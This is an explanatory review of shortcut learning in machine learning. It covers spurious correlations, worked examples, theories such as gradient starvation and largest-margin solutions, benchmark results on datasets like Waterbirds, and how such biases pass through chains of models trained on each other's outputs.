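# Spurious correlations and how shortcut biases pass through repeated learning

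## What shortcuts, priors and training rounds are

Shortcut learning happens when a system that learns from examples gets the right answer by relying on a feature, such as a background or a stock phrase, that accompanies the right answer in those examples but will not always do so. Researchers know the problem best from image classifiers and language models, but rats and students also learn shortcuts. One learner's output can become the next learner's training data, as when people learn a language from other people or developers train a language model on text that an earlier model wrote. A shortcut in the first learner can then reappear in the second, sometimes in a stronger form, and sometimes it disappears.

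### Cows on a beach

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) lists the labels that Clarifai, a commercial image tagger, gave to three photographs of cows. For cows on an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels described the scene ("water", "beach", "seashore") and none named an animal. The labels for a third photograph, also by the water, included "mammal" but not "cow".

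The tagger had probably learned to treat grass as a sign of a cow, though three photographs cannot establish this. A *core feature*, here the animal's body, determines the right answer, even when conditions differ from those of training. A *spurious feature*, here the grass, goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that relies on a spurious feature and fails where the correlation is absent or reversed. Training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label form the *majority group* (cows on grass, beaches without cows), and those in which it disagrees form the *minority group* (a cow on a beach, an empty meadow). When there are several labels and several backgrounds, researchers usually count each combination as a separate group.

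Beery and colleagues also ran an experiment with wildlife cameras that stay fixed in one place, so the background hardly changes between images from the same camera. Their classifier got 19% of test images wrong at the locations where it had trained and 41% wrong at new locations in the same region. Cropping each image to the animal cut these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Either the background left in the crops still affects the classifier, or something else, such as lighting or camera angle, changes along with the background.

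### Why ordinary test accuracy hides a shortcut

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data before training and test the model on it. Developers want the test images to have the same distribution as the training images, and a random split achieves this, but the test images then also contain the same spurious correlation. A shortcut therefore works as well on the test as it did in training.

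In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways, by using shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three would also pass a test with the same layout. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random guessing, so it had learned position. They needed an *out-of-distribution* test to discover this, meaning one whose data differ systematically from the training data, because the network would have passed any number of ordinary test images.

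Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly but get every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%, so a model could misclassify that whole group and lose only about one percentage point of average accuracy.

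A standard image network trained on Waterbirds reached 97.3% average accuracy. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, was 60.0%, on a task where random guessing gets 50%. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their test set to measure the rare groups well, then weighted the average by the skewed training proportions, so 97.3% is roughly what an ordinary held-out test would have shown. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either, because the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions. It had apparently fitted the exceptions one by one and kept the background rule for everything else.

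Worst-group accuracy can be measured only after someone has defined the groups, so it does not reveal a model's reliance on a cue that nobody has thought of.

### Data, learners, and three things people confuse with both

A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, separates the two formally. It first lists the attributes that correlate with a label in the training set, then tests which of them the trained model uses, which may be only a few. In the stars and moons example, the correlation between position and label would be in the data whichever network was trained on it, but Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network could not have used position as a shortcut, because it processes every part of an image in the same way.

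Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that *sampling noise* is one source of spurious correlation. If eight of ten cow photographs happen to have been taken in the morning, morning light correlates with cows in that sample and perhaps nowhere else. Adding photographs from the same source weakens this kind of correlation, but it doesn't remove the one between cows and grass, because cows really do stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues note that shortcut opportunities persist in very large datasets.

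*Label error* is a different defect, in which an example has the wrong label, such as a cow labeled "horse". A dataset can have many spurious correlations even when every label is correct. In small groups, though, the two problems can be hard to tell apart. Six wrong labels among the 56 waterbirds on land would corrupt more than a tenth of that group, and a researcher could mistake the bad labels for a persistent shortcut. This is partly why it helps that *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

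*Social bias* only partly overlaps with shortcuts. Amazon developed a hiring tool from past human decisions, and it favoured men, picking up gender from cues such as the names of women's colleges. Geirhos and colleagues use this case to argue that some, but not all, unfair algorithmic decisions come from shortcuts. A rule based on gender might keep predicting a biased employer's decisions accurately, in which case it would be unjust even though it never failed in the way a shortcut does.

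### One phenomenon, many names

In a 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues brought scattered research together under the term "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn from the training distribution but fails on data from elsewhere. They do not claim that the idea is new in principle, and they list older names for it, including *dataset bias*, *learning under covariate shift* and the *Clever Hans effect*. They also describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were actually smelling the paint.

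Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, tried to put the names in order:

- *Clever Hans behaviour* is the same thing as a shortcut. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language, and was in fact responding to the questioner's facial expressions.
- *Confounder*, in much machine learning writing, means the spurious feature. In the study of causation it means a common cause of two variables, so they recommend keeping the word for that.
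- *World-induced* correlations exist outside the dataset (waterbirds do live near water). *Sampling-induced* ones come from how someone collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

Their taxonomy sorts methods into those that detect shortcuts and those that mitigate them. Ye and colleagues add two neighbouring research areas. *Group robustness* aims at good accuracy on the group where a model performs worst, and *simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to favour simpler patterns, even where a more complex one predicts equally well.

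Researchers agree on names but not on a formal definition, which *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says the field still lacks. Ye and colleagues require that the spurious attribute occur with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a perfect correlation can still be spurious. This seems right, since a dataset with no minority examples is the hardest case and a definition should cover it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes that a spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks in training, but carries none in deployment. Taken literally, this would exclude Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label and the background adds no information. The looser definitions above cover all these cases, but they depend on a human judgement about what the task is.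 As Steinmann and colleagues observe, if the aim were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the distraction.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

If the training data fit both the core feature and the shortcut, something other than the data has to decide between them. Bayesian statistics has a convenient language for this. A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule that maps inputs to answers. The *prior* is how strongly a learner favours each hypothesis before it sees the data of the current round of learning. The *likelihood* is how probable the observed data are if a given hypothesis is true. The *posterior* is how strongly the learner favours the hypothesis afterwards, and Bayes' rule computes it from the other two:

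$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Here $h$ is the hypothesis, $d$ is the data, and $P(d)$ is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses. Dividing by $P(d)$ makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose a learner has just two possible rules for "cow", one based on the body and one on grass, and the grass rule has a prior of 0.8 because green is easy to detect. The learner is then trained on a thousand examples of cows on grass. Both rules predict every label equally well, so their likelihoods are equal and the posterior of the grass rule is still 0.8.

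Suppose the learner then sees one cow on a beach and allows for some error, so that a true rule matches the label with probability 0.9. The body rule scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the grass rule 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The posterior of the body rule is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, so one minority example is enough to outweigh a four-to-one prior in favor of the grass rule.

Learners can differ in how they use the posterior to choose a hypothesis. A *sampler* picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability, so with a posterior of 0.69 for the body rule, it would adopt that rule 69% of the time. A *maximiser* always picks the most probable hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed both kinds in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, and the difference between them matters a great deal over many rounds.

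Neural networks do not carry out this calculation, but their *inductive bias*, the set of assumptions that make some rules easier to learn than others, takes the place of the prior. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation method. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) explicitly treats the inductive bias of language models as their prior. For instance, training on next-word prediction favours frequent forms. The analogy is loose, but *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) supports it by proving, for one simple network and task, that a strong enough easy cue ends up suppressing the harder signal.

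### Rounds and chains

One model can pass what it has learned to another in several ways. *Fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *In-context learning* leaves the weights unchanged. A user puts examples in the prompt, and the model follows their pattern in its reply. *Distillation* trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, so the teacher's mistakes count as correct answers in the student's training.

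A *round* is one cycle in which a learner learns from data and produces data for the next learner. A *chain* is a sequence of rounds. Linguists call this process iterated learning. As Griffiths and Kalish describe it, the first learner sees data $d_0$, forms a hypothesis $h_1$ and uses it to produce new data $d_1$. The second learner sees only $d_1$, and so on. The third learner therefore receives information about $d_0$ only through the second learner's output.

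In real chains, developers may mix original data back in at every round, or add a *filtering step*, a check between rounds that discards or corrects hypotheses or data that fail a test.

Each learner's starting point also matters. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model afresh in every round. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) involves no training and feeds a fixed model's output back to it as input. In both designs, the starting point stays the same while the data change. If developers instead continue training from the previous round's weights, the prior changes too.

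### When 80% becomes 80%, 90% or 100%

Suppose a dataset has two labels and a cue that agrees with the label in 80% of the examples. A learner trains on it and then labels new inputs from the same source, and these labeled inputs become the next training set. How often does the cue agree with the new labels?

If the answer is still 80%, the correlation has passed on at full strength. This is compatible with *inheritance*, where a bias of one learner reappears in a learner trained on its output, but does not prove it. A learner that relied entirely on the core feature would also produce 80%, because the cue goes with the label in 80% of the inputs. Distinguishing inheritance from reliance on the core feature requires testing the learners on inputs where the cue is absent or reversed.

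An answer of 90% is *amplification*, meaning the learner's output shows the correlation more strongly than the data it learned from. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured this in a system that describes who is doing what in a photograph. Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the system's predictions. For the verb "tuning", the share of men rose from 87.8% to 100%. The average amplification was smaller, about five percentage points, and just under half of the verbs showed amplification.

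Wang and Russakovsky (2021) showed in *Directional Bias Amplification* that the measure lumps together different kinds of amplification and ignores how common each group is to begin with. Amplification is also always relative to the training data, as the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains, so a model that exactly reproduces a large disparity has an amplification of zero.

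One round can remove the minority group entirely. If a learner fully adopts the shortcut, it labels every example by the cue, so the cue agrees with its labels 100% of the time, even though the shortcut is right on only 80% of the original data. The next learner, trained on those labels, sees no counterexamples. As in the example of the thousand cows on grass, only the prior can favour the core feature.

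Agreement can also reach 100% by chance through *model collapse*, the loss of rare cases and diversity when models are trained repeatedly on generated data. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish an early stage, in which rare cases start to vanish, from a late one, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data. In their simplest model, each round draws a finite sample from the one before. A category missing from one sample can never return, so eventually only one category is left. The probability that a given category is the last one left equals its original frequency. With the 80% cue, four in five chains would therefore end at 100% agreement and one in five at 0%, and the average over many chains would stay at 80%. Amplification would shift that average in one direction, but we can't tell from a single chain that reaches 100% whether amplification or chance was responsible.

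Researchers disagree about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers. The two closest to the sense used here are the loss of rare data and shrinking variance. Others concern the model's error on real data, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but a second group disagreed because it had stopped rising.

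Collapse and bias can also change independently. Over successive rounds of training, a model's bird pictures might narrow to one species of gull and one of sparrow while 80% of the birds still appear on the matching background. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) therefore measures changes in social bias separately from collapse, and compares training on generated biographies with repeated training on the human-written data alone. Without that comparison, a change caused by repeated training could be mistaken for an effect of the generated text.

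## Theory of a single training round

The Bayesian learner in the cow example dropped the grass rule after seeing a single cow on a beach. Neural networks can keep using a shortcut for much longer. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds still relied on the background after it had fitted every exception in its training set, although a rule based on the bird alone would have fitted all the images too.

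The way training works explains much of this. *Gradient descent* starts from small weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The model therefore relies most at first on a feature that reduces the loss quickly, even if another feature would do better in the end. How long this lasts depends mainly on how many training examples don't fit the feature and whether the model can memorise them.

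### A worked example

Suppose the label $y$ is either +1 or −1. The core feature always equals $y$. The spurious feature equals $3y$ in 95% of the examples (the majority group) and $-3y$ in the other 5% (the minority group). The factor of 3 makes the spurious feature more prominent in the input than the core feature, like a large background behind a small bird.

A logistic regression model weights the core feature by $a$ and the spurious feature by $b$, then predicts the sign of the sum. Multiplying that sum by $y$ gives a score that is positive when the prediction is right. The score is $a + 3b$ for a majority example and $a - 3b$ for a minority example. Training minimises the average of $\log(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$.

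When both weights are zero, every example pulls on them equally hard. One gradient step at learning rate $\eta$, the number that sets the step size, gives

$$a = \frac{\eta}{2} \times 1, \qquad b = \frac{\eta}{2}\,(0.95 \times 3 - 0.05 \times 3) = \frac{\eta}{2} \times 2.7$$

A minority example now gets the score $(\eta/2)(1 - 3 \times 2.7) = (\eta/2)(1 - 8.1)$. This is negative, so the model misclassifies it.

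A larger feature gets a larger weight, which then multiplies that feature, so a cue three times the size of the core feature has nine times the influence. Its lower reliability reduces this only slightly, by a factor of 0.9. Even a cue that agreed with the label in 60% of cases would outweigh the core feature after the first step (9 × 0.2 = 1.8, against 1 for the core feature). If both features had size 1, the minority examples would be classified correctly from the start.

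If training continues at a learning rate of 0.1, the spurious weight rises to about 0.8 in roughly the first 40 steps. By then the model fits the majority examples well. The remaining errors are mostly on minority examples, which push the spurious weight back down. The core weight keeps growing, but the model doesn't classify the minority examples correctly until a little over 200 steps.

What happens in the very long run is a known result for linear models. If some linear rule classifies all the training data correctly, the weights converge in direction to the *largest-margin solution*, meaning the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. In this example there are two constraints, $a + 3b \geq 1$ and $a - 3b \geq 1$. Adding them gives $a \geq 1$, so the smallest solution is $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the model drops the spurious feature. (Strictly, the spurious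 weight settles near 0.49 while the core weight grows without limit, so the cue's share of the score shrinks towards zero.)

Without minority examples, only the first constraint remains. The smallest weights are then $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, and a minority example that appears later gets the score 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. More training doesn't help, because no example in the data contradicts the cue. This can happen to a learner in a chain if the previous learner labelled everything by the cue.

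### How memorising exceptions protects a shortcut

In the worked example, the model eventually stops relying on the shortcut, which did not happen on Waterbirds. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies almost the same set-up, with a perfect core feature and a larger but less reliable cue, but adds many dimensions of random noise. With this noise, the largest-margin solution can keep the shortcut.

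To see why, suppose there are 950 majority and 50 minority examples, each with 10,000 random noise values. The rule that uses only the core feature has weights with a squared length of 1. The shortcut weights of 0.1 and 0.3 have a squared length of only 0.1, but they give each minority example a score of −0.8. The model can raise those scores to 1 by putting small weights on the noise. Because each example's noise pattern is nearly unique and very long, raising one score by 1.8 adds only about 1.8²/10,000 to the squared length, and raising all 50 adds about 0.016. The noise weights slightly disturb the other scores, but doubling every weight makes up for that and still keeps the squared length below 0.5. The core-only rule is therefore no longer the smallest solution. A new minority example has different noise, so the memorised weights don't help it.

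Puli and colleagues proved that the largest-margin solution relies more on the cue than on the core feature when the minority group is small enough, the cue is large enough and there are enough noise dimensions. In their simulation, they trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. The cue had size 10 and agreed with the label in 90% of them. The model reached 100% training accuracy, but its accuracy stayed below 40% on test data where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. Many researchers had attributed shortcuts to models having more parameters than training examples, but this model had fewer parameters than examples.

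*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes a related effect that doesn't need separate noise dimensions. In real image data, the core features are messy, and a maximum-margin classifier needs larger weights the more examples it has to fit through them. Fitting only the minority through the core features therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting every example that way. The solution with the smallest weights uses the cue for the majority and the core features for the exceptions.

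### Gradient starvation

Largest-margin arguments describe where training ends up. A second line of work studies how the easy feature affects the learning of other features during training. In logistic regression, each example's gradient is scaled by $1/(1 + e^{\text{score}})$, which is 0.5 at the start but only about 0.05 once the score reaches 3. In the worked example, the majority examples reach that score by about step 40, mostly because of the cue. Although these examples make up 95% of the data and all contain the core feature, they have so little error left that the core weight then grows at less than a fifth of its initial speed.

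Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formalised this in *Gradient Starvation*. They split what a network can learn from a training set into separate directions, which they call features. Each has a strength $s$, which depends on the data and the network, and a response $z$, which measures how much the trained network's output uses it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network responding less to feature 2:

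$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

They proved that this happens in a two-feature model whenever feature 1 is stronger and the two features overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof assumes an extremely wide network whose output depends linearly on its weights (the *neural tangent kernel* regime).

An earlier theorem, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), indicates the size of the effect by limiting how confident a network can be about an input that contains only the weaker feature, if training stops once the network is confident about the whole class. Suppose the weaker feature's weight grows at most a tenth as fast as the stronger one's, and both start near zero. When the network is 99% confident on the training examples, it can be at most about 61% confident on an input with only the weaker feature, compared with 50% for a guess.

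The experiments in *Gradient Starvation* vary in how well they test this. One uses coloured handwritten digits, where colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy. But a quarter of the labels are random errors, so the digit's shape predicts the training label only 75% of the time. Colour is the better predictor in training, so a learner could prefer it without gradient starvation.

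Their experiment on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, is closer to the puzzle. The task is to tell blond from dark hair. Hair colour is visible in the image, but blond men make up only 0.85% of the training data. Ordinary training gave 94.6% average accuracy and 40.4% on the worst group. Pezeshki's team then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from growing more and more confident on easy examples. This raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy to 91.6%.

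This fits both gradient starvation and the memorisation account. Puli and colleagues designed losses that penalise scores above a threshold, which is nearly the same intervention. They reasoned that only the core feature can give every example the same score. Their losses also reduced shortcut learning on vision and language tasks, so the remedy seems to work, but these results don't show which explanation is right.

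Starvation isn't always harmful. If the strong feature remains reliable at test time, ignoring weaker ones protects the network from overfitting. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. Learning to follow the arrows does no damage in itself, but a network that follows them has no error left from which to learn chess.

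### A linear cue against an XOR signal

Linear models can't show how a network builds a complicated feature while a simple one is available. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed such a case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (June 2026). Their inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to learn how they combine.

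The third number, the cue, equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, so a *smaller* $\lambda$ means a stronger spurious correlation. These exceptions form the minority group. The remaining $d - 3$ numbers are random. The model is a two-layer network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. It trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples, and here every batch is new.

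Training goes through these phases:

- *Phase Ia* is very short. Some neurons start with a cue weight whose sign conflicts with the sign of their output weight. Within about $\sqrt{\log d / d}\,/\,\eta$ steps, the signs match in every neuron.
- *Phase Ib* lasts about $\log\log d\,/\,\eta$ steps. The cue weights now grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow by a constant factor per step, but from a much smaller base, because the push they get at the start is weaker by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. By the end of this phase, the network predicts from the cue alone on nearly all inputs.
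- *Phase II* takes up most of the training. The majority examples have large positive scores, so they produce little error and the cue weights grow more slowly. The growth of the XOR weights shrinks exponentially as those scores rise, so the signal never catches up.

Phase II is essentially gradient starvation, but in a network that learns new features. By the theorem, with probability approaching 1 as $d$ grows, majority accuracy is at least $1 - d^{-C}$ and minority accuracy is at most $d^{-C}$ for some constant $C > 0$. This happens with enough data, up to minor factors, to learn XOR if the cue were absent.

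The theorem has an important restriction. The minority share $\lambda$ has to vanish as the dimension grows, faster than $1/\log d$. Phase I doesn't need this condition, but Phase II does, as the approximate update for a cue weight $w$ makes clear:

$$w_{\text{new}} - w \approx \eta\, w\,\bigl(1 - \lambda - \psi(\bar\gamma)\bigr)$$

Here $\bar\gamma$ is the typical size of the scores and $\psi(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. The cue weights stop growing when $\bar\gamma$ reaches $\log((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$, which is about 2.9 for a minority of 5%. After that, errors on the minority outweigh the remaining errors on the majority, and the cue weights shrink. This reversal happened around step 40 of the worked example. The threshold grows without bound only as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

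There is still no full proof that the network eventually learns XOR for constant $\lambda$, but LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that it does. In simulations with 100 input numbers and ten neurons, several neurons learned the signal around step 500 when $\lambda$ was large enough. Others kept the cue, so the network split into two subnetworks and never fully lost the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also derived a formula for when the signal overtakes the cue in a single idealised neuron. With a starting signal weight of 0.01, cutting the minority from 10% to 1% makes this take nearly five times as long.

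### Noise-to-signal ratios

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the first stage of training, when a two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model. Each example is the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and random noise. At first, the influence of the core feature grows in proportion to its squared size times the share of examples in its class. The influence of the spurious feature grows with its own squared size times the difference between how often it appears in that class and in the other one. The numbers from the worked example again give a ratio of 8.1.

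Their second result concerns the end of this near-linear stage. Let $R$ be a feature's noise-to-signal ratio, meaning how much the feature varies between examples divided by its size. For a majority example, the contribution of the core feature to the output is at most

$$\sqrt{2}\,\frac{R_{\text{spurious}}}{R_{\text{core}}} + \text{small terms}$$

where the output the network aims for is +1 or −1. If the cue's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14. If it is a third, the bound is 0.47, which doesn't rule out much. A feature can be perfectly predictive and still have a high ratio. Birds come in many shapes and poses, for instance, while the water behind them looks much the same. But if the core feature has no noise at all, as in the worked example, the bound is infinite and tells us nothing.

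The bound also requires the minority to be a vanishing share of the data. The XOR theorem has the same kind of restriction, though the two proofs use different losses and methods.

Some evidence suggests that the early behaviour extends beyond these assumptions. When Yang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits, its output depended almost entirely on colour up to the second pass through the data. They also used the outputs from the first pass or two to guess which images belonged to minority groups, and sampled those images more often. On Waterbirds, with a much larger network than the theory covers, this raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 91.6%.

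Deeper networks may add a feedback loop. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that each layer amplifies the features whose changes most affect the network's output. A cue with an early lead has a large effect on the output, so it would gain further weight. They proved this only for special training procedures, but in ordinary networks trained on 121 datasets, the median correlation between the predicted and actual patterns of weights was above 0.85. One of their networks, trained to detect lipstick in photographs, relied on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with the same pair lowered its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2.

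### The teacher-mixture model

The results so far leave open how long a shortcut lasts when the minority doesn't vanish. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) exactly solved a simpler model, in which a linear classifier with very many input dimensions sees a new example at each step. The data form two clouds of points, each labeled by a linear rule called its "teacher".

In the spurious-correlation setup, both clouds have the same teacher, but positive labels are more common in one and negative labels in the other. A classifier can therefore do well just by recognising which cloud a point belongs to. It learns this cue on a timescale of $1/(\eta(v + \Delta))$, where $v$ measures the distance between the clouds and $\Delta$ their spread, and it learns the teacher's rule on a timescale of $1/(\eta\Delta)$. In the main example, cloud membership predicts the label correctly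 90% of the time, and the classifier learns it about 160 times faster than the teacher's rule. The classifier later abandons the cue and aligns almost perfectly with the teacher.

The model has three phases when the two clouds have slightly different teachers and a single linear rule can't satisfy both:

1. The classifier first does better on the group with more examples and less spread, because the labels in that group are more one-sided and the cue works better there.
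2. It then improves faster on the group with more spread, since those examples produce larger updates.
3. In the end it favours the group for which the share of the data times the standard deviation is larger.

In one example, one group has 75% of the data and a variance of 0.1, and the other has 25% and a variance of 0.5. Multiplying each group's share of the data by its standard deviation gives 0.24 and 0.18, so the model favors the larger group by the end of training, though it favors the smaller one for a while in the middle. Two-layer networks trained on rotated digits also changed which group they favored twice.

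In the third phase, the smaller group does worse because the model has to compromise between two rules. This would happen even without a cue, so it is not a shortcut in the sense used here. A single measurement of group accuracy can't distinguish this compromise from a shortcut. The group that does worse can also change during training, which, as Jain and colleagues point out, is a problem for methods that identify minority examples by the model's early mistakes.

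### Two kinds of noise

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) model training as a game whose players are the training examples. Each example's strategy is to push the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut, and its payoff is the drop in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread to more examples, and examples occasionally switch strategy at random.

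In this game, it is stable for everyone to play "core" or for everyone to play "shortcut". In the long run, the population ends up playing "shortcut" if each step uses the whole training set, and "core" if each step uses a small random batch. Small batches lead to "core" because some of them happen to contain many core players, who do well together.

Noise in the *data* has the opposite effect. A network that relies on colour can't separate two digits that share a colour but have different labels, so it has to memorise irrelevant details to fit both. The loss then falls without any progress on the core feature. In simulations of their equations, the core feature overtook the shortcut when data noise was low but not when it was high. They also found that adding random noise to images of coloured digits made the network rely more on colour, even though the noise was unrelated to the label.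 Puli and colleagues derived the same effect from the largest-margin solution, where memorisation protects the shortcut.

The game rests on strong assumptions, above all that the network already contains a core subnetwork and a shortcut subnetwork that barely interact. Li, Gai and Zhang did find three neurons for the digit and a separate one for the colour in a small network. Their evidence on batch size is weaker. Test accuracy was 98.1% with batches of 128 and 97.1% with the full training set, but the test data had the same colour correlation as the training data, so this comparison provides little evidence about shortcuts. Their finding that smaller batches reduced a direct measure of reliance on colour is more relevant.

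They also propose a formal definition, in which one feature is a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly follows it more often than the other when the two conflict. This definition implies that every imperfect model has a shortcut. But the proof treats the model's own predictions as a feature, so the definition seems too broad to separate shortcuts from ordinary mistakes.

### Agreements and unrealistic assumptions

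The theories agree most about the start of training, when a model learns a prominent cue that usually matches the label faster than a less prominent core feature. This holds for linear models and ReLU networks, and for logistic and squared losses. How prominent cues are in real images is an empirical question, studied in experiments on simplicity bias and feature availability.

They disagree about the end, and I think most of that comes down to the data they assume.

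Jain and colleagues, like LaBonte and Muthukumar, give the model new examples at every step. The model can't memorise exceptions, so it can get the minority examples right only by using the core feature, and the shortcut's influence fades unless the minority is vanishingly small. Puli and colleagues reuse a fixed training set, which can let the shortcut persist indefinitely. Image classifiers also usually train on the same pictures many times, and the Waterbirds network behaved as the fixed-data theory predicts.

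The results on batches also seem to conflict. Random batches favour the core feature in the game, yet the shortcut dominates in the XOR theorem, which also uses random batches. However, the XOR proof requires a vanishing minority and batches much larger than the number of input dimensions, which leaves little randomness in each step. Neither result shows what happens at ordinary batch sizes with a minority of 5%.

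Real networks break other assumptions too. Most of these models place the cue and the core feature in separate directions of the input, but in a photograph both are spread over thousands of pixels. The neural tangent kernel regime rules out learning new features, which the XOR network depends on. Nearly all the proofs start from small random weights, whereas the standard networks for Waterbirds and CelebA have already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Such a network may already represent both birds and backgrounds, so fine-tuning could involve choosing between existing features more than building new ones.

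Finally, several of the more hopeful results describe what happens if training goes on long enough, but developers often stop earlier. In the worked example, a model stopped at step 100 would have 95% accuracy but get every minority example wrong. Continuing the same run would correct them all by about step 230.

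## Experiments with planted cues in a single round

Proofs about shortcuts rely on simplified data and networks, so researchers also run experiments with ordinary ones. They plant a cue in a dataset, choosing how often it agrees with the label, and train a network on that dataset. Then they test the network on examples where the cue is absent or goes with the wrong label. They can also train a second network on the same task without the cue, which helps them tell whether the first did poorly because it relied on the cue or because the task is hard.

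### Coloured digits and Waterbirds

Coloured digits, which Pezeshki and colleagues used to test gradient starvation, are the simplest standard example. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, as in their version, and colour matches the label 90% of the time regardless of these errors, the training images split as follows:

- In 67.5% of the images, shape and colour both point to the label.
- In 22.5%, only colour does.
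- In 7.5%, only shape does.
- In 2.5%, neither does.

On the test images, a network that used only colour would score 10%, and one that used only shape would score 75%. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7%, which is much closer to the score for colour alone.

Waterbirds has few wrong labels, so a network could classify almost every image from the bird alone. About 73% of the training images show landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land.

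Skewed group proportions cause much of the failure on birds with the wrong background, which might otherwise be explained by those images being hard to recognise. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 40% of the Waterbirds images. Worst-group accuracy was 58.2% when they selected the images at random and 83.3% when they made the four groups as equal in size as the data allowed. Balancing helped on seven of their ten datasets but lowered worst-group accuracy on two text datasets and one set of photographs.

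### Networks that ignore all but the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate two classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, because all its positive examples lie on one side of zero and all its negative examples on the other. A five-slab feature needs four pieces, because the classes alternate across five bands.

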